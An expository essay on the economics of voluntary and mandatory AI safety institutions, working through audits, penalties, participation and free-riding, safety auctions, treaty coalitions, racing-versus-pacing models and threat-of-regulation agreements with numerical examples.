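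More frequent inspections do not always solve the problem either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an audit of a company that handles personal data. The auditor checks 8 of the company's 20 safeguards and notices a fault in a checked safeguard 80% of the time, so the chance of catching any particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%. Over three annual audits, that chance rises to 1 − 0.68³, or about 69%.

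Mistakes accumulate over repeated audits too. Suppose each audit has a 6% chance of leading to a wrongful punishment, and the other values in our example stay the same. With one audit, the penalty must be between 1.73 and 4.67. With three, an honest member has a 17% chance of at least one wrongful punishment, and the range becomes 0.87 to 1.65, which halves the minimum but cuts the maximum by almost two-thirds. A single audit that caught 69% of faults, with the same 6% chance of wrongful punishment, would allow any penalty from 0.72 to 4.67. This comparison supports the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* to improve detection within each audit, for example by using automated checks and concentrating on the safeguards most likely to fail.

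Inspection costs money, so an institution may prefer to inspect less and punish more. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives a simulated example in which the best policy was to audit less often as penalties rose. A voluntary institution can save less this way because large penalties may drive honest developers away.

### When the developer controls the evidence

So far, p_c has been something the institution chooses. In practice, a developer controls much of what inspectors can see, since it holds the training data, the test results and the model. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses how much to spend on reducing harm and how easy its system is to audit. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Regulators can punish the vendor for harm only if someone has evidence.

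In this model, the vendor makes its system exactly as auditable as its customers require, because being more open would expose it to more penalties. Customers who would find it expensive to change vendors monitor less, since evidence of a problem is of little use to them if they cannot leave. The vendor then has less reason to reduce harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

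In the worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing to reduce it. The vendor reduces it to 37% when switching costs are high and there are no independent audits, and to 27% when switching costs are lower. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero, though that figure depends heavily on the values chosen for the example. The ranking is more informative, and it suggests that an institution should insist on access to evidence before it argues about fines. Liability for the harm itself also works in the model when inspection is weak, because it does not depend on evidence that the vendor controls.

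### What a mandate changes

A mandate makes staying out unlawful. If the government catches an outsider with probability q and imposes a penalty P, the outside option falls from 0 to −q·P. The participation condition becomes

V − C − p_h·F ≥ −q·P

Either the benefits a voluntary scheme offers members or the penalties a mandate imposes for staying out can be enough to make a developer join. In the example with F set at 2, honest membership leaves the developer 0.32 worse off before we count any benefits, so a voluntary scheme must offer benefits worth at least 0.32. A mandate can offer none if the expected penalty for staying out, q·P, is at least 0.32, for instance with an 80% chance of catching outsiders and a penalty of 0.40.

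The developer is better off under the voluntary scheme, but someone has to provide the benefits of membership. A voluntary scheme also protects the developer against bad rules, because it can stay out if the rules cost it more than membership is worth to it. A mandate, by contrast, can make it bear compliance costs of up to q·P. But as with the earlier safety pledges, the developer may refuse rules that would greatly benefit the public.

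Developers do not necessarily lose from a mandate, since each may gain from its rivals' caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that compulsory insurance could raise frontier developers' profits by bringing them all into a common safety regime.

Neither q·P nor V appears in the compliance condition, so a mandate gives members no new reason to be honest, and the minimum penalty needed to deter cheating stays at 1.02. A government may be able to detect cheating better if it uses its powers to demand documents and question staff under oath.

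*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) shows how much this can matter in banking. Banks can detect more money laundering if they pool what they know about suspicious transactions. However, a bank that reports a risk may trigger an expensive investigation and reveal its methods to competitors, so it has reason to understate what it knows. In simulations using 1.4 million artificial transactions, banks that shared nothing achieved 54% of the best possible result for society. A mandate to share raised this to 56%, while a scheme that also rewarded accurate reports raised it to 87%.

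The successful scheme pays each bank according to how well its reports match what investigators later confirm. Under its scoring rule, a bank does best on average by reporting its true estimate. One well-known rule of this kind charges the square of the error. A bank that thinks a transaction has a 30% chance of being criminal expects a charge of 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.25 (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1²) if it reports 10%.

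Ni and colleagues also find that under intense competition, voluntary sharing can be worse than no sharing, because understated reports mislead everyone who relies on them. A similar scheme that scores reports against confirmed outcomes might help with common AI failures, but it would be much harder to use for catastrophic risks, since there may be no confirmed outcomes until it is too late.

A larger penalty for defying the law will not make a developer comply if leaving the market already costs less than complying. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard changes nothing if firms already exceed it. A stricter one increases safety spending but reduces profits, and an overly strict one may drive the AI provider out of the market. Subsidies for safety work raise both safety and profits but require public money, some of which the government could recover by taxing the companies that benefit.

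### Costs that the institution cannot see

An institution could set benefits and penalties precisely if it knew each developer's costs, but usually only the developer knows them, and it has reason to exaggerate them. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such problems. It starts from a desired result and looks for rules that will lead self-interested people to it, even though they know things the designer does not. The field is nicknamed "reverse game theory", as *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) mentions. That paper applies the theory to AI agents, not to the companies that build them.

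The institution has to satisfy a participation condition for every developer it wants to include. Suppose safety work costs one developer 2 and another 6, and neither would gain anything by staying out. The institution must offer each of them 6 to attract both. The first developer then keeps a surplus of 4, which economists call an information rent. The institution cannot offer the first developer only 2, because that developer would claim that its costs were 6 as well. If the institution offers everyone 4 to save money, only the first developer joins.

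The developers that join a voluntary scheme tend to be those that can easily meet its safety rules. Some may already do most of what the rules require, so joining adds little more than paperwork. If members are safer than outsiders, the reason may simply be that safer developers chose to join.

Hidden costs still matter under a mandate. In *Inequality-Aware Regulation* (2026), a government sets quality requirements for a firm that may shut down and whose costs the government cannot observe. If the government knew the costs, it could set prices at which the firm just broke even. Because it doesn't know them, higher requirements mean either larger surpluses for low-cost firms or a greater chance that a high-cost firm closes.

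### When outside options differ

*Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models* (Martimort and Stole, 2022) points out that textbook models usually give everyone the same outside option. That is unrealistic where rivals make competing offers or companies have different fixed costs. It is probably unrealistic for AI developers too, because a famous company may attract customers without a safety certificate, while a newcomer may need one to be taken seriously.

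*Participation constraints in adverse selection models* (Jullien, 2000) derives the best contract when participants' outside options depend on their hidden characteristics. The lowest-cost participants normally gain the most when outside options are equal, but when they differ, participants in the middle of the range may gain nothing or be excluded.

The simplified example below shows how this can happen. Its three developers differ in what safety costs them and in what they could earn outside the institution. Each joins if the reward for joining covers the sum of these two amounts.

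| Developer | Cost of safety | Outside option | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Middle-sized | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Newcomer | 5 | 1 | 6 |

A reward of 6.5 attracts the established company and the newcomer but not the middle-sized one. Raising it to 7 attracts all three, though the middle-sized company is then no better off than if it stayed out, while the other two each gain 1 by joining. An institution that assumed only high-cost developers would refuse to join could direct its extra help to the newcomer, which would have joined without it.

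One response is to offer different terms to different developers, as insurers do when they charge careful customers less. Developers may then lie about which terms they qualify for. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter a false report as the company's gain from the report divided by the chance that the report is penalized. A company that gains 2 and has a 50% chance of being penalized needs a penalty of 4, while one that gains 1 and has a 10% chance needs a penalty of 10. The company that needs the largest penalty may therefore not be the one with the most to gain. The insurer must also make the whole package of premiums and penalties better for each honest customer than its best alternative, so it faces the same two conditions as a safety institution.

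### Rewards for the willing or a rule for everyone

Self-selection can be useful when the benefits of safety work are modest, because it leaves out developers whose work would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the developers with costs of 2 and 6 would each prevent harm worth 4. A mandate makes both do the work, which prevents harm worth 8 at a cost of 8, for a net benefit of 0. A reward of 4 attracts only the developer with a cost of 2, for a net benefit of 2. The reward doesn't count as a cost because it only moves money from one party to another.

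If each developer would prevent harm worth 10, the mandate has a net benefit of 20 − 8, or 12. The same reward of 4 attracts only the first developer and yields a net benefit of 8. A reward of 10 would attract both and match the mandate's net benefit, but someone would have to provide 20 in funding. For large harms, a voluntary scheme can fail because nobody will fund large enough rewards.

Both calculations assume that the two developers would do equal good. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) considers a regulator who knows the average benefit but not who provides most of it. We can adapt the example by supposing that the two developers prevent harm worth 5 on average. A reward of 5 again attracts only the developer with a cost of 2.

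| Harm prevented by the low-cost developer | Harm prevented by the high-cost developer | Net benefit of a mandate | Net benefit of a reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 | −2 |

The mandate achieves 2 in every case. The reward does better if the willing developer is the one whose work matters, and does harm otherwise. Kang proves that a regulator who wants the best worst-case result should set a minimum for everyone. When the only choice is whether to take part, this means a mandate, or no intervention if a mandate's burdens would outweigh its benefits. But if the regulator knows that the most willing participants also tend to do the most good, the best policy is a uniform reward equal to the average benefit.

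Kang's main example is vaccination. People eager for a COVID-19 vaccine may already have been avoiding crowds, so vaccinating them protected others less than vaccinating the reluctant would have. With mpox, by contrast, the people at greatest risk of catching and spreading the disease may also be the most eager to get the vaccine.

AI developers could fit either pattern. A company that already tests its models thoroughly can join a testing scheme with little extra work, but its joining changes little, which favors a mandate. But the companies with the most capable models may also have the most safety expertise, in which case the scheme attracts those whose caution matters most. The first pattern seems more worrying for extreme risks, because one careless developer with a sufficiently capable model could cause a disaster no matter how many others had joined. Kang's model also assumes that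 the regulator can observe what each participant does, so it doesn't cover secret cheating.

### An auction for safer models

A fixed standard, whether voluntary or compulsory, gives developers no reason to exceed it. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose making developers compete on safety. Their regulator does not need to know how much each developer values approval. The procedure has four steps:

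1. The regulator announces a minimum safety score and a deadline.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits the model. The spending is its "bid", which it cannot recover even if the regulator rejects the model.
3. The regulator tests the models and rejects any that score below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Developers may release both models in a pair, but only the developer of the safer one receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

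Suppose that reaching the minimum costs 0.50, and that one developer values release and the premium at 0.40 each. Under a fixed standard, it would spend 0.50 to gain 0.40 from release, so it does not submit a model. In the auction, suppose the value that competitors place on the premium is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.50. Under the formula that Bornstein and colleagues derive, a developer should then spend the minimum plus the square of its own premium value, here 0.50 + 0.16, or 0.66. This is more than 80% of competitors spend, so the developer expects 0.32 from the premium and 0.40 from release. Its expected gain after spending is 0.06, so it submits a model that is safer than the minimum.

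Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%. These are the larger gains from calculations that involved no real developers and assumed distributions for how much developers value release and the premium. The difference in participation almost disappears when the minimum is very cheap or very expensive to reach.

The method also needs a single safety score that the regulator can measure reliably, and it assumes that a given score costs every developer the same. To check that higher scores cost more, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers on sets of faces and found that the classifiers treated racial groups more equally when the sets included more data from the minority group. This is reasonable evidence for one kind of fairness, but weak evidence about the cost of preventing a model from helping with a biological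 attack. Developers competing for a premium might also improve whatever the test measures and neglect other dangers.

In the model, the law requires every developer to submit its system before releasing it, and a developer that does not participate keeps its product off the market. The 15% gain in participation therefore means that developers release more systems, not that more of them freely accept the rules.

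If developers could release their models without joining, the developer in the example would stay out, because it would get 0.40 from releasing its model as an outsider and only 0.06 from the auction. Even a developer that valued the premium at the maximum of 0.50 would expect a net gain of 0.25 from the contest, which is less than the 0.50 needed to reach the minimum. To attract volunteers, the regulator would have to offer a much larger premium or set a much lower minimum. The auction is therefore better suited to encouraging developers to exceed a legal requirement than to replacing one.

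## How does the choice change when it depends on who else joins?

So far we have assumed that membership is worth a fixed amount, V, no matter who else joins. In practice a developer can free-ride on its rivals' safety work, so its outside option improves as more of them join. A scheme can therefore be good for every developer and still fail to attract them all.

### Why five join and the sixth stays out

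Treaties raise the same problem, because no court can force a country to sign one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied which agreements countries would keep without enforcement. In the model, as set out in a chapter on environmental treaties by the UN agency FAO, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

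Suppose six developers can each do safety work that costs 4 and gives every developer, including the one that does it, a benefit of 1. A developer acting alone would spend 4 to gain 1, so none does. If all s members of a pact do the work, each gains s − 4, which is positive only if the pact has at least five members.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
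| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | no outsiders |

A pact of five is stable. If one member leaves, the other four would gain nothing by continuing, so the pact ends and the leaver gets 0 instead of 1. The sixth developer stays out because it gets 5 outside and would get only 2 inside. A pact of six is not stable, because a member that left would get 5 instead of 2 while the other five continued.

With five of the six developers in the pact, the total gain is 10, close to the 12 they would gain if all of them joined. But the stable pact does not grow with the industry. With 20 developers and the same costs, it still has five members, and the total gain is 80 out of a possible 320. Every developer would also prefer to stay outside while others join, so a pact may never form if too many hold out.

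A member-only benefit can make full membership stable if it is worth at least 3 to each developer. A developer that leaves while the pact continues saves the 4 it spent on safety work but loses the 1 it gained from that work, so without the benefit it would come out 3 ahead. Paying six developers 3 each in cash would cost 18, but the pact creates only 12. The benefit therefore has to cost less to provide than it is worth to members.

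In Barrett's model, members also choose how much to do. FAO's example has ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Treaty members cut pollution by the amount that is best for them as a group, so they cut more as the group grows. With no treaty, each country has a payoff of 3,800. With two members, each member gets 4,000 and each outsider 4,600. A third country would also get 4,600 by joining, so it loses nothing. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops growing at three members. A three-member treaty raises the total payoff for all ten countries from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

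The treaty stays small because its members can only weakly punish a country that leaves. The others reduce their pollution cuts to the level that now suits them best, but in a large group one departure barely changes that level. Barrett also tried a model in which countries deal with each other repeatedly, and again found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. According to FAO, large treaties tend to be stable only when full cooperation would improve little on what countries do anyway. This is another reason not to judge a safety scheme by its number of signatories. Somewhat encouragingly, AI has only a few frontier developers, whereas about 150 countries signed the climate convention.

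### Can a cleverer scheme get everyone in?

Economists have designed many mechanisms for paying for shared goods efficiently, but they usually assumed that everyone had to take part. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, dropped that assumption. In their game, people first decide whether to participate, and then the participants use the mechanism. Everyone benefits from the shared good, including those who don't participate. Saijo and Yamato found that in many situations full participation is not an equilibrium.

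The original result covered people with identical tastes and wealth. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) extends it to people who differ, for mechanisms that charge each participant according to how much they value the good. In one example, two people have wealth of 3 and 4, and value an amount y of the shared good at 2 ln y and 3 ln y respectively. Each person's payoff is this value plus the wealth they keep.

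If both participate, the mechanism charges the first person 2 and the second 3, and provides 5 units of the good. The first person gets 1 + 2 ln 5, or about 4.22. By staying out, that person would keep all 3 units of wealth and still benefit from the 3 units of the good that the other pays for, getting 3 + 2 ln 3, or about 5.20. The second person would also do better by staying out if the first participates, getting 6.08 instead of 5.83.

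If a developer stays out of a safety institution, the other members will usually go ahead without it. The usual test of individual rationality misses this because it compares joining with a world in which nobody provides the good. Saijo and Yamato show that people will join if they expect enough others to stay out. As the group grows, a larger share must stay out before joining is worthwhile.

The result is weaker when a shared good is all-or-nothing, because some equilibria are then efficient (Nishimura and Shinohara 2006). Some AI risks may be like this, since one careless developer could cause the disaster that the others are working to prevent. Suppose each of our six developers gets a benefit of 6 if all of them do the safety work and nothing otherwise. A developer's net benefit would fall from 2 to 0 if it left, so full membership is stable. Having nobody do the work is also stable,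 because a developer acting alone would spend 4 and get no benefit.

### How people treat free riders

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people form institutions that leave free riders outside. At the University of Amsterdam, 164 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 points per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot earned each of the four players 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in another.

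In 22 of the groups, players could first form an institution. Each player said whether they were willing to join. The willing players learned their number and then voted, and a single "no" stopped the plan. If the institution formed, each member had to put all 20 points into the pot, and the members split a cost of 2 points. Outsiders could contribute as much as they liked and still shared in the pot. This setup resembles an AI race more closely than the earlier experiment with two communities, in which outsiders got nothing from the members' cooperation.

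In the 0.4 version, an institution of three gives each member 23.3 points, while an outsider who pays nothing gets 44. With four members, each gets 31.5. If players care only about points, three should join and one should free-ride, just as five out of six developers did. In the 0.65 version, two members are enough to make an institution worthwhile. The players behaved quite differently:

| | 0.4 version | 0.65 version |
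|---|---|---|
| Institution formed when three players were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Institution formed when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Share of all institutions formed that had four members | 83% | 68% |

Players rejected 77% and 63% of the institutions that would have left one person outside. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfairness. But players still paid something into the pot when they had no institution, which reduced what they lost by refusing. Their average payments imply that they earned about 22.5 points each in the 0.4 version, compared with 23.3 in an institution of three, and 33.6 compared with 38.3 in the 0.65 version. The same four people also kept meeting, so refusing may have been a way to pressure the holdout into joining next time.

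The chance to form an institution raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the 0.4 version. In the 0.65 version, average contributions were 14.1 points with that chance and 12.4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance variation. When groups in that version failed to form an institution, they contributed only 8.5 points. Failed negotiations may have made members less cooperative, or the groups that failed may have been less cooperative to begin with.

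Members could not break the rules, so this is evidence about joining, not compliance. If developers behave similarly, a pact that leaves out a major rival may collapse even though its members would benefit from it. But the prospect of collapse also gives that rival a reason to join.

### Rules that wait for enough members

A pact can include this refusal in its terms by taking effect only when enough developers have joined. If our six developers set the threshold at six, one that stays out gets 0 instead of 5, so it does better to join and get 2. Signing is also safe, because a developer has no obligations unless the others sign too. The safety pledge between two developers in the earlier model worked this way.

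However, the threat may not be credible. If five have signed and the sixth refuses, the five would still gain 1 each by going ahead, so the sixth may wait for them to change the terms. The players in Amsterdam often carried out such a threat, but company directors who answer to shareholders might not.

A high threshold also gives the least willing developer a veto. If each of the six has an independent 90% chance of signing, all six sign only 53% of the time. At least five sign 89% of the time, but a threshold of five allows one free rider. A seventh developer that enters the market after the pact takes effect would also benefit from the other six's safety work without having signed.

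### Penalties for outsiders

A pact can penalize outsiders instead of rewarding members. In the six-developer example, a penalty of 3 reduces the outsider's payoff from 5 to 2, the same as a member's.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes such a penalty for climate policy. Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a 15-region model of the world economy. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation.

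For the United States, for example, a tariff makes joining the better choice. Suppose the other high-income countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. With no tariff, the United States loses $1.2 billion a year as a member and gains $7.0 billion as an outsider. With a 4% tariff, it gains $35.5 billion as a member and loses $8.6 billion as an outsider.

Penalties work less well when the rules are demanding. With a target carbon price of $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even when facing a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions cost them more than the penalty. With few members, few countries charge the tariff, which weakens the penalty further. At moderate tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower average carbon price than the $50 target. A safety institution that asks for too much could similarly produce less safety than one that asks for less.

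Tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, whereas many punishments also hurt the punisher. AI companies have no equivalent penalty. A cloud provider that refused to serve a developer outside the pact would lose a customer. It might also break competition law, which, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), already worries developers that want to work together on safety. A government could impose the penalty instead, but joining becomes less voluntary as the penalty grows.

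Even governments may hesitate to penalize countries that stay out of a treaty. Nordhaus's tariffs would require changes to international trade law, including a ban on retaliation. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He also stresses that a treaty has to enforce compliance among its members, which a penalty for staying out does not do.

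### Repeated dealings

Developers that expect to deal with each other for years can punish cheating by no longer cooperating. In the earlier table, each of the two companies earned 6 if both were careful and 3 if both cut corners, while a company that cut corners alone earned 8. Suppose they face this choice every year, and each values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's. Each promises to be careful until the other cuts corners, and to cut corners forever after that, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

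Staying careful is worth 6/(1 − d), and cheating is worth 8 + 3d/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good if d is 0.4 or more, as it is for any reasonably patient company. But if the rival takes two years to notice, the cheat earns 8 twice and the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.4, so d must be at least 0.63. If the rival takes three years, d must be at least 0.74.

A grim trigger becomes hard to use in larger groups. If one of six developers cheats and the other five abandon their precautions in response, those five hurt themselves too, so they will be tempted to forgive. Nordhaus makes the same criticism of such punishments in climate agreements.

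A narrower punishment is to exclude only the company that cheats from something valuable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that arranges for AI companies to share computing power and data. The broker charges a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress, and companies stay honest because they could lose access to future deals. This works only if those deals are worth more to a company than what it could gain by cheating once. A company that expects cheating to give it a permanent lead may not care whether its rivals will deal with it afterwards.

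### When a disaster would ruin both firms

Companies may also hold back because a disaster would ruin them too. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties that could each start an AI that designs its own successors. A party that starts one gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both.

If two such projects are twice as dangerous as one and r is 0.75, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Both start and lose 0.5 each, though neither would lose anything if both held back. But if the technology is either disastrous or harmless, a second project may add no danger. Suppose r is then 1.5. If the rival holds back, a party gets 0 by holding back too and −0.5 by starting. If the rival starts, the party gets −1.5 by holding back and −0.5 by starting. Each does best by copying the other. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may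 be extremely flammable. If one insists on lighting candles, the other might as well light some too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing, firms face a similar problem over time. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and the safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the leader passes the threshold, the firms share a risk of disaster, which may rise with the leader's distance beyond it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, where α is greater than β.

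"Pacing" means keeping level with the safety threshold. If one firm is ahead of the other when the threshold catches up with it, the leader starts pacing. The other firm races until it catches up with the leader, and then both pace.

To see when pacing is an equilibrium, suppose for illustration that α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, and that disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 40% − 20% = 20% a year. If both pace, they move at half speed and their profits grow by 10% with no risk. Racing together thus adds 10 percentage points of growth but brings a disaster rate of λ, so it is more profitable than pacing together if λ is below 10%. In general, this boundary is (1 − g)(α − β).

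Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to half speed, it gives up half of its own 40% growth, or 20 points, and the rival's growth continues as before. Slowing down for a while is worthwhile only if λ is above 20%, or (1 − g)α in general. These two boundaries create three regions:

| Disaster rate | What can be an equilibrium | Reason |
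|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Only racing | Both firms earn more by racing together |
| 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing | Pacing pays if the rival will pace too |
| Above 20% a year | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing even if the rival will not |

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which the leader is level with the safety threshold. If its rival will never slow down, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by waiting, so it races. If the rival will pace after catching up, waiting is better. An institution could do a lot of good here without fines or rewards, by convincing each firm that the other will slow down.

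Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the boundaries in our example fall to 5% and 10%, because firms sacrifice less growth by keeping pace with safety research. Patience can help too, since the risk may be greater later in a race. Timing matters because a leader already far above the safety threshold will keep racing instead of waiting for safety to catch up.

The grim trigger also works in this model. When the disaster rate never exceeds the upper boundary, the threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing if and only if both firms earn at least as much from pacing together as from racing together. The threat cannot make them pace at lower risks.

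As with the earlier pledges, harm to the public does not affect the firms' choices, so in our example they would race at a disaster rate just under 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would sustain restraint more easily if they took some of that harm into account.

### Hidden progress

A firm can pace only if it trusts its rival to do the same, but AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay of L years between building a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed, when it also starts to earn profits and create risk.

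Now suppose a rival takes L years to notice that a firm has secretly started racing. In that time the firm builds a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival cannot close if both race from then on. However long the delay, pacing is impossible in the low-risk region and possible in the high-risk region. Between those regions, pacing is possible only up to a maximum delay. With our numbers and a discount rate of 30% a year, that maximum is about three years if the disaster rate is 15%, but only about six months if the rate is 11%.

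As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by hosting evaluators from METR, an outside organization that tests AI models. The evaluators would not need the power to punish, because the rival's response would be punishment enough.

Monitoring has to catch enough violations to deter cheating without burdening firms so much that they no longer want the agreement, much like the earlier range of acceptable fines. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) derives both limits for two countries that agree to restrain AI development. We can apply these limits to the earlier payoffs of 6 for mutual care, 8 for cheating and 3 for a race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 3. When they catch 40% of violations, cheating yields an average of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, the same as mutual care, so they must catch at least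 that share. Each side will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by at most 3, because beyond that it would prefer the race.

### What a model of two firms leaves out

With only two firms, any departure ends the pact, so neither can free-ride on a group that carries on without it, and the problem of the sixth developer doesn't arise. With more firms, a third can race while the other two hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most advanced firm, so once the third had passed them, the other two would lose business without making anyone safer. Whether firms hold back would then depend on the least cautious one.

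In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while each one's research adds to a danger that threatens them all. As the number of companies grows, each one's research accounts for a smaller share of the total danger, so each has less reason to slow down.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions borrowed from another scenario, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

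Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

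## Does voluntary adoption depend on the threat of a law?

A pact among companies, such as the accord of September 2026, may have no penalties of its own. The threat of a law can sometimes serve as the penalty, provided the companies believe that the government will pass one if they do too little. Most research on this threat concerns pollution. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think that voluntary schemes work best when the threat is strong.

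### How a threat makes a deal possible

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that offers a company an agreement under the threat of legislation. To illustrate, suppose a law with a 40% chance of passing would require 100 units of safety work at a cost of 1 each. An agreement would let the company choose its own methods, which would cut the cost to 0.8 a unit.

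If the company refuses the agreement, it expects to pay 0.4 × 100, or 40. It will therefore accept up to 50 units, which also cost 40. The regulator expects legislation to yield 40 units on average, so it will accept any agreement for at least 40. Both would accept any agreement for 40 to 50 units.

The exact number depends on bargaining power. If the regulator can make the final offer, it will ask for 50 units, which leaves the company no better off than under the threatened law. If the company can make the final offer, it will propose 40 units, pay 32 and keep the whole saving of 8. If they agree on the midpoint, the company does 45 units and saves 4.

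The deal shrinks as the threat fades:

| Chance that the law passes | Least the regulator accepts | Most the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 100 |
| 40% | 40 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Segerson and Miceli reach the same conclusions more generally. With a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, and a stronger threat usually produces more work. A strong enough threat makes the ideal amount possible but does not guarantee it, since the company in our example might negotiate the amount down to 80 units. The existence of an agreement is poor evidence of safety, because even at a 10% threat the two sides sign one, but for about a tenth of what the law would require.

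An agreement can suit both sides even if it does not make the work cheaper. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, assume that each extra unit costs more than the last. Suppose q units cost q²/100. A law requiring 100 units would then cost the company 100, so a 40% chance of the law would cost it 40 on average. The same 40 would pay for about 63 units under an agreement, compared with the average of 40 units expected from the possible law. The regulator also avoids the effort of getting a law passed.

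### Signing to gain time

Most environmental agreements are not legally binding, so a regulator can respond to a broken promise only by going back to the legislature. In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, Glachant (2004) points out that a company may therefore sign just to postpone the law, with no intention of complying.

In the first example, suppose that cheating delays the threatened law by a year, and that the company counts a cost one year away at 75% of its size. Cheating then costs it 30 instead of 40, so it will keep an agreement only if the work costs no more than 30, which pays for 37.5 units. The regulator wants at least 40 units, so no deal exists that the regulator would accept and the company would keep. Such a deal requires the company to count next year's costs at 80% or more of their size. That condition may be hard to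 meet for an AI developer that expects market leadership to be settled in the coming year.

Companies can also lobby to weaken the law, which makes an agreement look better by comparison but also weakens the punishment for breaking the agreement. Glachant finds that agreements do better than legislation when lobbyists have little influence and the company is patient, or when lobbyists have a lot of influence and the company is impatient.

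### When the threat covers a whole industry

If a government threatens every company in an industry with a law, each would prefer that the others do the work needed to avoid it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. Each company earns 100 minus the square of the number of units it cuts. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 and will otherwise impose a tax of 4 per unit emitted. Under the tax, each company would cut 2 units and pay 32 on the remaining 8, leaving it with 64.

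| | B volunteers | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A volunteers** | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
| **A does not** | A earns 100, B earns 84 | A earns 64, B earns 64 |

If B volunteers, A does better by staying out, but if B stays out, A does better by making the whole cut of 4 units itself than by paying the tax. So one company meets the target alone and the other does nothing. The cut then costs 16, instead of 8 if they split it, because each further unit a company cuts is more expensive. In a larger industry, the smallest group that can profitably meet the target does so for everyone.

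A more ambitious target is riskier. If the regulator wants to cut emissions to 12, a company that volunteers alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax needed to reach that target. Both companies may then choose not to volunteer and accept the tax instead.

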